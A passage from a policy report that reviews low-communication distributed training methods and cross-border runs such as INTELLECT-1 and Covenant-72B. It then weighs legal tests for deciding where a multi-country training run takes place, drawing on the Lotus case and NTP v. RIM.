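Because the order of events depends on failures and network delays, two runs with the same data would normally end with different weights. The system therefore records an "event tape" of which learners contributed to each merger, how many tokens they had processed and when they failed. Engineers can use the tape to replay the run and get exactly the same weights. The developer would also have a detailed record of each learner's part in the training.

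The design is mainly meant to keep very large systems running. The team tested this in a simulation that assumed each chip is interrupted once a year, which in a system of 1.2 million chips means an interruption every 26 seconds.

| Arrangement (all figures simulated) | Useful work, 150,000 chips | Useful work, 1.2 million chips | Time with some training under way, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
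| One group that stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 27% |
| One group that regroups without the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 59% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 100% |

Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) includes a chart comparing the 88% for eight learners with the 27% in the first row. The 58% in the second row is a fairer comparison, since Google had already used regrouping for Gemini 2.5. The actual experiments ran on thousands of chips, not a million, and the failure rate is an assumption. Still, the simulation suggests a reason to use such methods that is unrelated to distance. A developer might divide one campus's chips into learners to protect a run from failures, and could then move some of those learners elsewhere with little further change to the software.

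### The effect on model quality

The most systematic evidence comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas and synchronizing every 30 steps. They tuned the settings separately for each combination, which makes the comparison unusually fair. For three of the model sizes, the table gives the loss with data parallelism (average prediction error; lower is better) and the difference with DiLoCo.

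| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More replicas make the result worse, but by less as models grow. Charles and colleagues used these data to derive scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size. The formulas predicted that DiLoCo with two replicas would outperform ordinary training above a few billion parameters. The team then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo did perform better, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

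DiLoCo's advantage over ordinary training comes from its outer optimizer, not from dividing the run. With a single replica, which saves no communication, it still beat ordinary training at every model size. A developer with one large site could use the same optimizer. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo at 2.4 billion parameters, using two replicas raised loss by about 0.3% and using eight raised it by about 1.5%.

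Even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of computation. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times the computation and lowered the loss by 5.4%. As a rough estimate based on that rate, a developer would need about a quarter more computation to make up for the 1.1% penalty of using eight replicas. The trend suggests that the penalty is smaller for larger models.

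The Decoupled DiLoCo team compared finished models on benchmarks. These were versions of Google's Gemma 4, trained on text and images with eight learners:

| Parameters | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

(For the 2-billion model, the paper prints two sets of averages. These are the ones that agree with the individual scores.)

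The Decoupled DiLoCo paper concludes that the method matches ordinary training at every scale. This holds for text, but the image scores are lower in all three comparisons. The gap may close with longer training, because the 2-billion-parameter model beat ordinary training on both text and images when it trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion. Mixture-of-experts models scored about the same with either method. Simulated hardware failures had little effect on the scores.

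Two attempts to save more only partly worked. With 16 learners instead of 8, the 2-billion model's text average held steady, but its image average fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce this loss. Compression to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but compression to 2 bits raised it by 32% and made the model nearly useless on images.

The limit on learners restricts the number of loosely connected groups, but each group can contain any number of chips or even several nearby data centers. A run divided among three countries therefore needs only three groups. Much less is known about how training would work across a hundred small sites.

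### Google's test across four US regions

All the quality comparisons could have been run inside one data center. To test the method over real distances, the Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners across the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data center, because each exchange finished within the time of one training step.

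Douillard writes on Google's own page that the model trained across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, a capacity "relatively achievable" with the existing internet connections between data centers. He adds that it trained more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

The paper calls the factor-of-20 comparison "somewhat contrived" because the team made no effort to reserve more than the minimum bandwidth, whereas a large project would arrange for better links in advance. NVIDIA's test shows how well conventional synchronization can work over such links. The important result is that the slow links added almost no time, and this does not depend on the weak baseline.

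Other figures in the announcement do not come from this run. The page compares a bandwidth of 0.84 gigabits a second with 198 for ordinary data parallelism, but both come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers. The benchmark averages, 64.1% against 64.4%, are for Gemma 4 models. Google DeepMind's post on X also called the 12-billion-parameter model a Gemma, but the paper describes a custom design in the style of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. The paper therefore shows that a model of this size can train quickly across four regions, but the evidence that the method preserves quality comes from other models.

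### The nanochat dispute

Loss and benchmark scores after pre-training may miss damage that appears only when a developer turns the model into an assistant. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (November 2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues looked for such damage using nanochat, a compact open-source program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage from raw text to a working chatbot. They pre-trained a model of about 550 million parameters on eight workers that synchronized every 100 steps.

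After pre-training, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, against 0.207 for ordinary training. Larger problems appeared in the next two stages, training on dialogues and fine-tuning. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, the ordinary model reached 33% and the DiLoCo model 25%, the score expected from guessing. On a combined measure of chat ability, the DiLoCo model scored 0.016 and the ordinary model 0.119. When Acker and colleagues switched to ordinary training after the DiLoCo pre-training, the scores stayed just as low.

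They suggest that the workers' internal representations drift apart during the long separate phases, so their average predicts text fairly well but is no longer a coherent basis for learning new tasks. They call the damage irreversible. If they are right, a developer could not split a model's pre-training across sites and later repair the damage at one site.

The result may not hold in general. The DiLoCo model's loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's during pre-training. Acker and colleagues consider this consistent with the scaling-law experiments, but Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight replicas. The two studies used different data and different intervals between exchanges, so their losses are not strictly comparable. Still, a gap three to four times as large suggests that the nanochat setup had its own problems,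 possibly poor settings. A model with half a billion parameters also scores so low on many of these tests that differences are hard to measure.

In response, the Decoupled DiLoCo team ran its own experiment on three 5-billion-parameter models, each already trained on 1 trillion tokens. One had been trained in the ordinary way and two with Decoupled DiLoCo, and the team put all three through the same later training.

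| Test | Ordinary | Decoupled | Decoupled, with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

Nothing here resembles the collapse in nanochat. The team says the nanochat model was already worse after pre-training, and that later stages don't make up such a difference. That seems plausible, and the larger experiment deserves more weight. But it doesn't settle the question, because both decoupled models dropped about three points on MMLU-Pro. The jump of almost 12 points in mathematics is probably too large to be an effect of the method, and suggests that single runs vary a lot. The later training was also a light version of Google's usual recipe, so there is still no public test of how divided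 pre-training affects the long reinforcement learning that current models go through.

### From the tested models to the frontier

Every site in low-communication training must have room for a complete replica of the model, which rules out very small sites. During ordinary training, a replica stores three values per parameter: the weight and two values kept by the optimizer AdamW. Streaming DiLoCo adds another copy of the weights and the outer optimizer's memory, for a total of five values, or 66% more. Most of this extra data can stay in cheaper, ordinary memory until its fragment of the model is due to be synchronized. Douillard and colleagues calculate that this reduces the extra demand on the AI chips' memory to about 2% for a model of 100 billion parameters, whose three basic values take up about 1.2 terabytes. For the sample run's 2 trillion parameters, the same three values take up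 24 terabytes, which would fill 300 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any computation began. Large data centers have far more chips than that, but a cluster in an office basement would be too small.

The gap in scale is a more serious reason for caution. Google's largest quality comparison used a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 3×10^22 FLOP. The sample run is about 13,000 times as large. Other groups have trained bigger models with variants of DiLoCo, including the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, but nobody has published a test near the frontier. The scaling laws suggest that the method improves with size, but they are based on models of up to 10 billion parameters, and extrapolating to much larger models could fail for reasons that small models don't reveal. Developers may also prefer methods that leave the mathematics of training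 unchanged, as Meta did for its training across buildings.

If the method does scale, the sample run could use much slower links. With exchanges at every step, its sites needed about 18 terabits a second to finish each exchange in about 1.8 seconds. If they instead synchronized each fragment every 100 steps and kept training during the transfers, the 32 terabits of a full exchange could be spread over about an hour, at 37 seconds a step. Each site would then need an average of 8.6 gigabits a second in each direction. With 4-bit values it would need about 2.2, near the bottom of the range that Google used for its 12-billion-parameter model. States A, B and C would no longer need a special cable between them to take part in the same run.

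## Training runs that have crossed national borders

Since 2024, startups have trained language models across national borders, over ordinary internet connections and on other people's chips. Prime Intellect, which builds software for pooling chips, directed two of the best-documented runs. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model the company pre-trained from random weights in five countries. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on an existing model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three runs, in which another startup, Covenant AI, pre-trained a model.

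| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed by | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI |
| Owners of the machines | 30 approved contributors | One trusted cluster, plus anyone who joined | Anyone who joined, at least 70 participants |
| Location | Five countries, three continents | "Globally distributed" | "Globally distributed" |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
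| Stated link speed, gigabits a second | 0.5 to 4 | About 0.6 | 0.5 down, 0.11 up |
| Training between exchanges | 38 minutes | About 22 minutes | 20 minutes |

These are decentralized runs, because many independent parties supplied the chips. All the figures come from the organizations that did the training.

### INTELLECT-1 and the cost of crossing an ocean

INTELLECT-1 is the only one of the three runs whose developer counted the countries involved. Companies and private individuals in North America, Europe and Asia supplied up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, in as many as eight data centers. Pre-training took 42 days in October and November 2024 and covered 1 trillion tokens, which required about 6×10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

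Each machine held a full replica and trained alone for 100 steps. The replicas then synchronized by the original DiLoCo method, sending 8 bits per value around a ring that ran from the United States to Europe, on to Asia and back. All the chips waited during the exchange, so Jaghouar and colleagues could measure what distance cost them:

| Location of the machines | Median time for one exchange | Share of time spent training |
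|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Most of the loss occurred when training first spanned an ocean, and low network capacity caused it more than distance did. In a ring of 14 machines, each machine has to send almost 19 gigabytes per exchange. Sending that much in 469 seconds requires an average of about 0.3 gigabits a second, less than the slowest link was supposed to provide. Fast connections became slow for no visible reason, and some exchanges took twice the median time. Prime Intellect wrote a program that continually measured the links and reordered the ring to make its slowest connection as fast as possible. It also found that the private network it had set up between the machines was slowing intercontinental traffic.

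A company with its own fiber would avoid much of this delay, and later methods keep the chips computing during the exchange. The 17% of time lost in the global configuration is therefore closer to a worst case than to the usual loss from training in several countries.

The set of machines also changed during the run, growing from four to 14. When a new machine joined, the others usually paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current model. Once, four of 12 machines dropped out together, which disrupted training enough that the team went back to a checkpoint. Each country's share of the work therefore varied from week to week, and the technical report gives no breakdown by country. Its list of contributors includes both firms such as Hugging Face and people identified only by online nicknames.

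The finished model, INTELLECT-1, was mediocre. It scored 37.5 on the MMLU exam questions and 72.3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Meta's LLaMA-13B, which is somewhat larger and was trained conventionally on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9 and 81.1. INTELLECT-1 beat several older models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU. Kryś and colleagues also find that the early cross-continental models trail others of their size, but note that the developers mainly wanted to show that such training was feasible. The models were also trained on different data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the distance between the machines.

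### Covenant-72B and open participation

Covenant AI, working with researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, went further than Prime Intellect had in pre-training by not choosing who took part. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for contributing computing power. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each update.

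Open participation creates a problem that an ordinary developer doesn't have, because some participants may send useless updates to collect the reward. The run dealt with it in rounds:

1. Every participant trains its replica for 20 minutes, which is 30 steps, on data assigned to it.
2. It compresses the resulting change in the weights and uploads it to a storage account at Cloudflare, an American internet company.
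3. A program called the validator tests a sample of the uploads. It applies an update to the model and checks whether the model's error falls. If the error falls more on random data than on the data the participant was supposed to use, the participant gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work.
4. The validator selects up to 20 updates, and every participant downloads them and merges them itself.

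The validator is a central point, but it doesn't merge anything. All participants perform the same merge on their own machines and end up with the same weights, so this run has no equivalent of the coordinator in state D of the sample run. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9, so almost a third of the submissions never entered the model, even though participants' chips had computed them.

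To compress the data, each participant sends only the 64 largest values from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It stores the remainder in a local buffer and adds it to the next round's values, so that small changes are eventually sent. Lidin and colleagues report that this reduces traffic by a factor of more than 146, and that an exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were in use 94.5% of the time.

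The stated link speeds don't quite fit that result. At 14 bits for each value sent, one update of a 72-billion-parameter model comes to about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 of them at 0.5 gigabits a second would take roughly ten minutes. If the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips rather than to the whole participant, the download would take 75 seconds, close to the reported time. The run may therefore have needed about 4 gigabits a second per participant. Many data centers can supply that, but it is much more than a household connection provides.

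Lidin and colleagues tested their model and others under the same conditions. The FLOP figures are calculated with the 6ND rule, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion | In a conventional cluster | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
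| LLaMA-2-70B | In a conventional cluster | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| Psyche Consilience, 40 billion | Over the internet | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | Over the internet | 6.0×10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

(INTELLECT-1's scores are lower here than in its own report because the questions came without worked examples.)

Covenant-72B roughly matches two conventional models that were trained with more computation. This is the best evidence so far that training over the internet can produce a competent model of substantial size, but the comparison is not controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and training data has improved a lot since then. The last phase of Covenant's pre-training also included a good share of instruction data, which may help on exam questions. These differences in data could mask a loss in performance caused by the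 training method, which only a comparison with the same model trained on the same text in one data center would reveal.

A large training run over the internet can also produce a poor model. Only approved participants took part in training Psyche Consilience, which used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested still scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on every test in the table, and it did no better than guessing on MMLU.

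Covenant-72B is also relevant to the nanochat dispute, in which a small model pre-trained with DiLoCo could not then be trained to act as an assistant. Covenant AI fine-tuned its model outside the network on 14.8 billion tokens, after which it scored 67.4 on MMLU. Compared with K2's chat version, it was clearly worse at school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0) and better at competition problems (26.3 against 19.1). These results are uneven but nothing like the nanochat model's failure, and Covenant-72B is more than a hundred times as large.

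### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In pre-training, every replica changes its weights and has to synchronize the changes with the others. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is writing answers to problems, which changes no weights. A machine doing this work needs a recent copy of the model and a list of problems, but it does not need to exchange anything with the other machines writing answers.

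Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 around this division. It started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and kept all weight updates in one trusted cluster. Outside contributors, some possibly using consumer-grade graphics cards, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems. A formula picked each contributor's problems so that nobody could choose the easy ones. For each round, the cluster collected 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, and used them for eight updates. It then sent the new weights, 62 gigabytes, to the contributors through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average.

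Traffic in the other direction was tiny by comparison. If every answer had reached the maximum of about 32,000 tokens, the whole batch would have totaled about 134 million tokens, or half a gigabyte of text.

Because sending the weights takes time, the contributors always worked with an outdated model. To test whether this harms training, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers from versions up to four steps old. It improved as fast as it did with fresh answers. In the main run, the answers came from versions about two steps old, which let the machines work without waiting for one another. In the experiment with shorter answers, the cluster needed about 22 minutes for its part of a step, and a full batch of checked answers was ready about 22 minutes after each broadcast, so the training chips were hardly ever idle.

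Dishonest contributors are easier to catch here than in pre-training. Contributors send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with every answer. A validator runs the finished text through the model and compares the values, which is up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Other checks catch people who cut answers short to save computing time or use a smaller model.

According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the contributors' machines accounted for 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, or about 82% of the total for this stage. This ratio is surprisingly high. Generating text takes 2 operations per parameter per token and a weight update takes 6, so the contributors would have had to generate more than 13 times as much text as the cluster trained on. Some waste is normal, because the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, so the software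 discards those answers and requests more. The figure may also reflect the machines' capacity more than the operations they performed. Even so, under this arrangement a country could host most of the computation in a training stage without hosting any weight updates.

The quality of the resulting model is uncertain. Prime Intellect says that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, and the share of problems it solved did rise during training. But Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They add that this may be due to the training recipe or problems common to reinforcement learning, rather than the use of scattered machines. Although the run is good evidence that training can be divided this way, it is only weak evidence that doing so doesn't reduce the model's quality.

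Large developers have also used asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which some chips write answers while others update the weights, though the two groups are not necessarily far apart. Jaghouar and colleagues name Meta's Llama 4 among the models trained this way. Such a developer could move the chips that write answers abroad and would mainly have to send them new weights from time to time. For the sample run's 2 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, every transfer would be 4 terabytes and take about 21 minutes over a link of 25 gigabits a second.

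Transformer argues that if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, developers may no longer need the huge facilities and new fiber routes that make training easy for governments to notice. Erdil, the Epoch AI researcher it interviewed, warned that people understand reinforcement learning less well than pre-training. His caution was reasonable in 2025 and applies especially to tasks in which the model works for hours with other software before anyone can score the result. A machine doing such tasks needs more than a copy of the weights, and INTELLECT-2 did not test tasks of this kind.

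### The distance to the frontier

The sample run, at 4×10^26 FLOP, falls within the range Epoch AI assumed for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model. INTELLECT-1 used about 1/6,700 as much computation as the sample run, and Covenant-72B about 1/840. Newer frontier models have probably used more computation than Gemini 2.5, so the fractions would be even smaller for them.

For INTELLECT-2 one can only work out a ceiling. Two weeks of 22-minute steps would allow about 900 steps. If every answer had been of maximum length, the updates would have taken about 2.3×10^22 FLOP, and the whole stage, with the contributors' share, about 1.3×10^23. That is one 3,000th of the sample run, and the real figure must be well below it, since the model was aiming at answers of 10,000 tokens or fewer. (The full training run behind INTELLECT-2 is much larger, because it includes everything Alibaba did to produce QwQ-32B.)

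A pledge with a threshold of 2×10^26 FLOP would therefore not have covered any of these runs, even if all of the work had been done in one country. The runs show that it is technically possible to train one model across borders, but not that a developer could stay under such a threshold by dividing a run that exceeds it.

Recruiting enough contributors to close the gap would be hard, judging by Covenant's own figures. A participant with eight chips processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, or 5.1×10^18 FLOP in a little over 21 minutes. At that rate, finishing the sample run in 100 days would take about 11,500 such participants with 92,000 B200 chips between them. The design could not accommodate that many, because each participant downloads every accepted update. At 2 gigabytes each, 11,500 updates make 23 terabytes per round, which would take more than 12 hours to download even at 4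 gigabits a second. Eight chips also could not hold a model of 2 trillion parameters during training.

Alternatively, the number of groups could stay at about 20 while each grows to some 4,600 chips. But a group of that size is a data center, owned by a company with an address and a power contract. Decentralized training would then use the same kind of facility as Google's or Meta's distributed runs, but with more owners.

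Prime Intellect is more optimistic. Its INTELLECT-1 report notes that the Bitcoin network grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years because its operators earned money, and argues that community pools for AI could likewise outgrow any single company's data centers. Bitcoin shows that rewards can attract a great deal of hardware, but its miners work independently and exchange almost nothing, while replicas in pre-training have to exchange billions of values. The comparison fits reinforcement learning much better when the machines are generating answers.

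Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in this field had raised about $145 million. Divided among 92,000 chips, that is less than $1,600 a chip, far below the price of a B200. The startups don't buy most of the chips, but they have to give owners a reason to lend them, since owners could rent them to ordinary customers instead.

Still, the computation used in the largest run with good results grew about eightfold in the roughly 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and the publication of Covenant-72B. If that pace continued, such runs would reach 4×10^26 FLOP in just over four years, but the frontier would have advanced by then. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and the arithmetic above suggests that growth will slow unless contributors with whole data centers join.

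Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B weakens the point about slowness, since its training run spent a smaller share of its time waiting than INTELLECT-1's did, even though the model was seven times larger. It does not refute his claim, because each participant had eight top-end data center chips and the run was hundreds of times too small to be a frontier run. Erdil thought training across multiple small data centers was more feasible, and a developer with three large sites in three countries would be in that position. No developer appears to have confirmed a frontier run across countries, but one could have happened without the public knowing, since the large companies rarely disclose where their sites are.

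## Where a run spread over several countries takes place

Even if a developer announced a frontier run across several countries and published the location of every chip, each government involved would still have to decide whether the run had taken place on its territory. In the sample run of 4×10^26 FLOP, chips in states A, B and C perform 40%, 35% and 25% of the computation, the coordinator that merges their updates is in D, and the developer has its headquarters in E. Depending on the test a government uses, this run took place in three or four states at once, in A alone, in D, or in E. Courts have dealt with similar questions in cases about a collision at sea, an email service, an online casino and, recently, an AI model.

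### Five territorial tests

| Test | A run takes place in | Sample run | After ten points move from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part | Every state where some of the work happens | A, B, C and perhaps D | A, B, C and perhaps D |
| Largest share | The state with the largest national share | A | B |
| Coordinator | The state where the coordinator is | D | D |
| Assembly | The state where the finished weights first exist as a whole | D | D |
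| Direction | The state where the people in charge of the run work | E | E |

The any-part test covers A, B and C, but D is less clear. Suppose the coordinator in D merges every weight once per 100 steps, using ten operations per weight each time. With batches of 140 million tokens, the sample run has about 240,000 steps and so 2,400 mergers, which take roughly 5×10^16 FLOP in total. One chip running at 5×10^14 operations a second could do that in under two minutes. A treaty could set a minimum to leave out such small contributions, but that would exclude D, even though every update passes through it.

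The largest-share test gives a single answer unless there is a tie, but a small shift in computation can change that answer. If the developer moves ten percentage points of the computation from A to B, the shares become 30%, 45% and 25%, and the run now counts as taking place in B. Moving anything over 2.5 points, or 1×10^25 FLOP, would be enough. The model would be as capable and as dangerous as before. The result also depends on how a treaty groups territories. If B and C belonged to a union that joined the treaty as one party, their combined 60% would exceed A's 40% even if no computation moved.

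The case for the coordinator test is stronger than D's tiny share suggests, because every replica depends on the merged weights. But a coordinator is easy to move. The developer would have to copy the shared weights and the outer optimizer's memory to another country and start the program there. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, with both sets of values stored at 32 bits, the copy would be 16 terabytes and would take less than an hour and a half over a link of 25 gigabits a second. The coordinator may also have no single location. The algorithm in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides it into several shards that exchange data with one another, and a developer could in principle put them in different countries.

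In the simplest version of the sample run, the assembly test also places the run in D, where the finished weights first exist after the last merger. If the developer then copies the merged weights to a site in B and fine-tunes them there, the finished model first exists in B, so the test places the run in B instead. Even a week of fine-tuning in a sixth state that had no part in pre-training would move the entire run there under this test. Where the weights first existed also has little to do with who can use them afterwards, because the developer can send copies anywhere within hours.

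The direction test gives the same result when the developer moves work between sites, and it identifies the people who could obey an order to stop. But "directing" is hard to define. The company's legal seat, the office where executives approved the run and the engineers who monitor it may be in three different countries. If directing means monitoring, and the engineers work in shifts across time zones, the place of direction changes several times a day. The test would also allow a state to host any amount of training for foreign developers without any of those runs counting as taking place there.

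### Ties, missing coordinators and sites that drop out

The largest-share test gives no answer when a run is split evenly between two states. Exact ties would be rare, but near-ties are almost as awkward. If two states have 50.05% and 49.95% of a run, the answer can depend on whether the count includes steps that the developer repeated after a suspected hardware fault, as Google did with about 0.25% of the steps for Gemini 2.5. The any-part test avoids this problem because it places the run in both states.

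The coordinator test gives no location for a network without a coordinator, such as the Covenant-72B run, in which each participant did its own merging. The assembly test places such a run in every state that hosted a participant at the end, because every participant held the finished weights. If the sites divide the weights among themselves, as the buildings in Meta's Llama 4 run did, the finished model may not exist as a whole anywhere until somebody saves a complete copy. The direction test still works as long as some organization is in charge, which has been true of every decentralized run so far. If no organization were in charge, only the tests based on where the computation happens would remain.

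Other runs have a coordinator, but nobody can know each country's share until the run ends. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the coordinator keeps a global count of steps and ends the run when that count reaches its target. By then, the learners (the groups of chips that train separately) have completed different numbers of steps, because some were slower or went offline. Suppose the site in A is offline for a fifth of the sample run, and training continues until the total reaches 4×10^26 FLOP. A's share then falls from 40% to about 35%, while B's rises to 38% and C's to 27%. The largest-share test would place the run in B, although nobody planned this and nothing changed at the site in B. A government that has to decide in advance whether to allow a run could rely only on the developer's plan.

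Failures also keep some work from reaching the finished model. In the published algorithm, a learner that misses a merger replaces its own version of that fragment with the merged one and loses the work it did on the fragment in the meantime. Rejected updates, like those in the Covenant run, are lost as well. If a state's only participant had every update rejected, chips in that state would have computed for the run without affecting the result. A treaty would have to choose between counting all the operations performed and counting only those that influenced the weights. Counting all of them is much simpler, because inspectors can estimate how much computation a site's chips performed without tracing what happened to the results.

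### The *Lotus* and shared jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules about conduct, judge cases under them and enforce them. When an act crosses a border, the state where it begins can claim jurisdiction under subjective territoriality, and the state where it is completed can claim it under objective territoriality. If someone fires a gun across a border and kills a person on the other side, both states can prosecute.

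In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, applied objective territoriality in the *Lotus* case. On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him for manslaughter. A Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that only French courts could try an officer for what he had done on a French ship.

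The Permanent Court of International Justice first distinguished acting abroad from judging events abroad. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but it may judge foreign events in its own courts unless some rule forbids it. The judges then treated each ship as the territory of the state whose flag it flew, so negligence in France had, in effect, caused deaths in Turkey. Many countries regarded an offense as committed on their own soil if one of its elements, and above all its effects, took place there. The judges found no rule of international law against this. They also held that the negligence and the deaths were legally inseparable, since neither alone made up the offense. Each state could therefore deal with the whole incident, not only the events on its own ship, which the judges called concurrent jurisdiction.

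This reasoning supports applying the any-part test to the sample run. If each of the five states had made it a crime to train so large a model, E could prosecute because the act began there, and A, B and C because the training took place there. D could cite the mergers. C could also try the developer's managers for the whole run, rather than only a quarter of it, if it could arrest them.

The analogy is imperfect because a collision needs two ships, whereas the sites in A and C could have carried on without B. The judgment also does not settle whether a state has kept a promise, because it established that Turkey was free to prosecute, not that it had to. State C could have jurisdiction over the entire run and still argue that it had never promised to stop a run if it hosted only a quarter of it.

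The judges were also evenly divided, and the president's casting vote decided the case. Judge Loder, one of the dissenters, objected to the idea that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. States later changed the rule for collisions by treaty. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state can bring criminal proceedings over a collision on the high seas, so Turkey could not try Demons today. The treaty rule applies to collisions and similar incidents and does not change the broader reasoning about effects.

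No state has territory in orbit, so if satellites performed 60% of a run, the largest-share test, read literally, would have to ignore most of the computation. The nearest analogy here is also the treatment of ships. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registered a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, much as a flag state does over its ships on the high seas. A treaty on AI training could go further and count the satellite as part of that state's territory. A developer might then register its satellites in a state that had made no pledge, as shipowners have long registered vessels wherever the rules suited them. The direction test avoids this problem as long as the people in charge of the run are on Earth.

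### A relay in Canada and a casino computer in Antigua

Patent courts have had to decide where computer networks are located, because a patent applies only in the country that granted it, while the parts of a network can be anywhere. In one American case, BlackBerry users in the United States exchanged email through a relay in Canada owned by the device's maker, Research In Motion (RIM). NTP, which held patents on linking email to wireless networks, sued RIM, and a jury found that the BlackBerry system infringed them. The Federal Circuit decided RIM's appeal in *NTP, Inc. v. Research In Motion, Ltd* (2005).

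NTP's patents contained system claims, which cover a set of connected devices, and method claims, which cover a series of steps. Daniel and Caplan (2005), in *NTP v. RIM*, reported that the court treated the two differently when a component was abroad. RIM's relay in Canada did not prevent infringement of the system claims. Under the court's test, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters' *IP News* (2005), a system is used where "the system as a whole is put into service". That was the United States, because RIM's customers controlled the transmission of messages and benefited from the system there. The relay's location did matter for the method claims, because a method is used within the United States only if every step takes place there, according to a case summary, LexPlug's *NTP, Inc. v. Research In Motion, Ltd*.

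A training run is both a system of connected data centers and a method, a series of calculations and mergers. If the sample run is treated as a system, the obvious place is E, where the developer controls it and receives the finished model. If it is treated as a method, it took place in no state, because no state hosted every step. A pledge that followed the method rule would be almost worthless, because the developer could avoid it by doing 99.9% of the training in A and processing a few batches in one other country.

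The system rule is also hard to apply. Osborne (2006), a patent lawyer in New York, complained that the decision made terms such as "control point" and "beneficial use" even vaguer for systems spread across borders. With email, the same customers sent the messages and benefited from them. But in a training run, engineers in one country may control the system while the company earns its money from users in many others.

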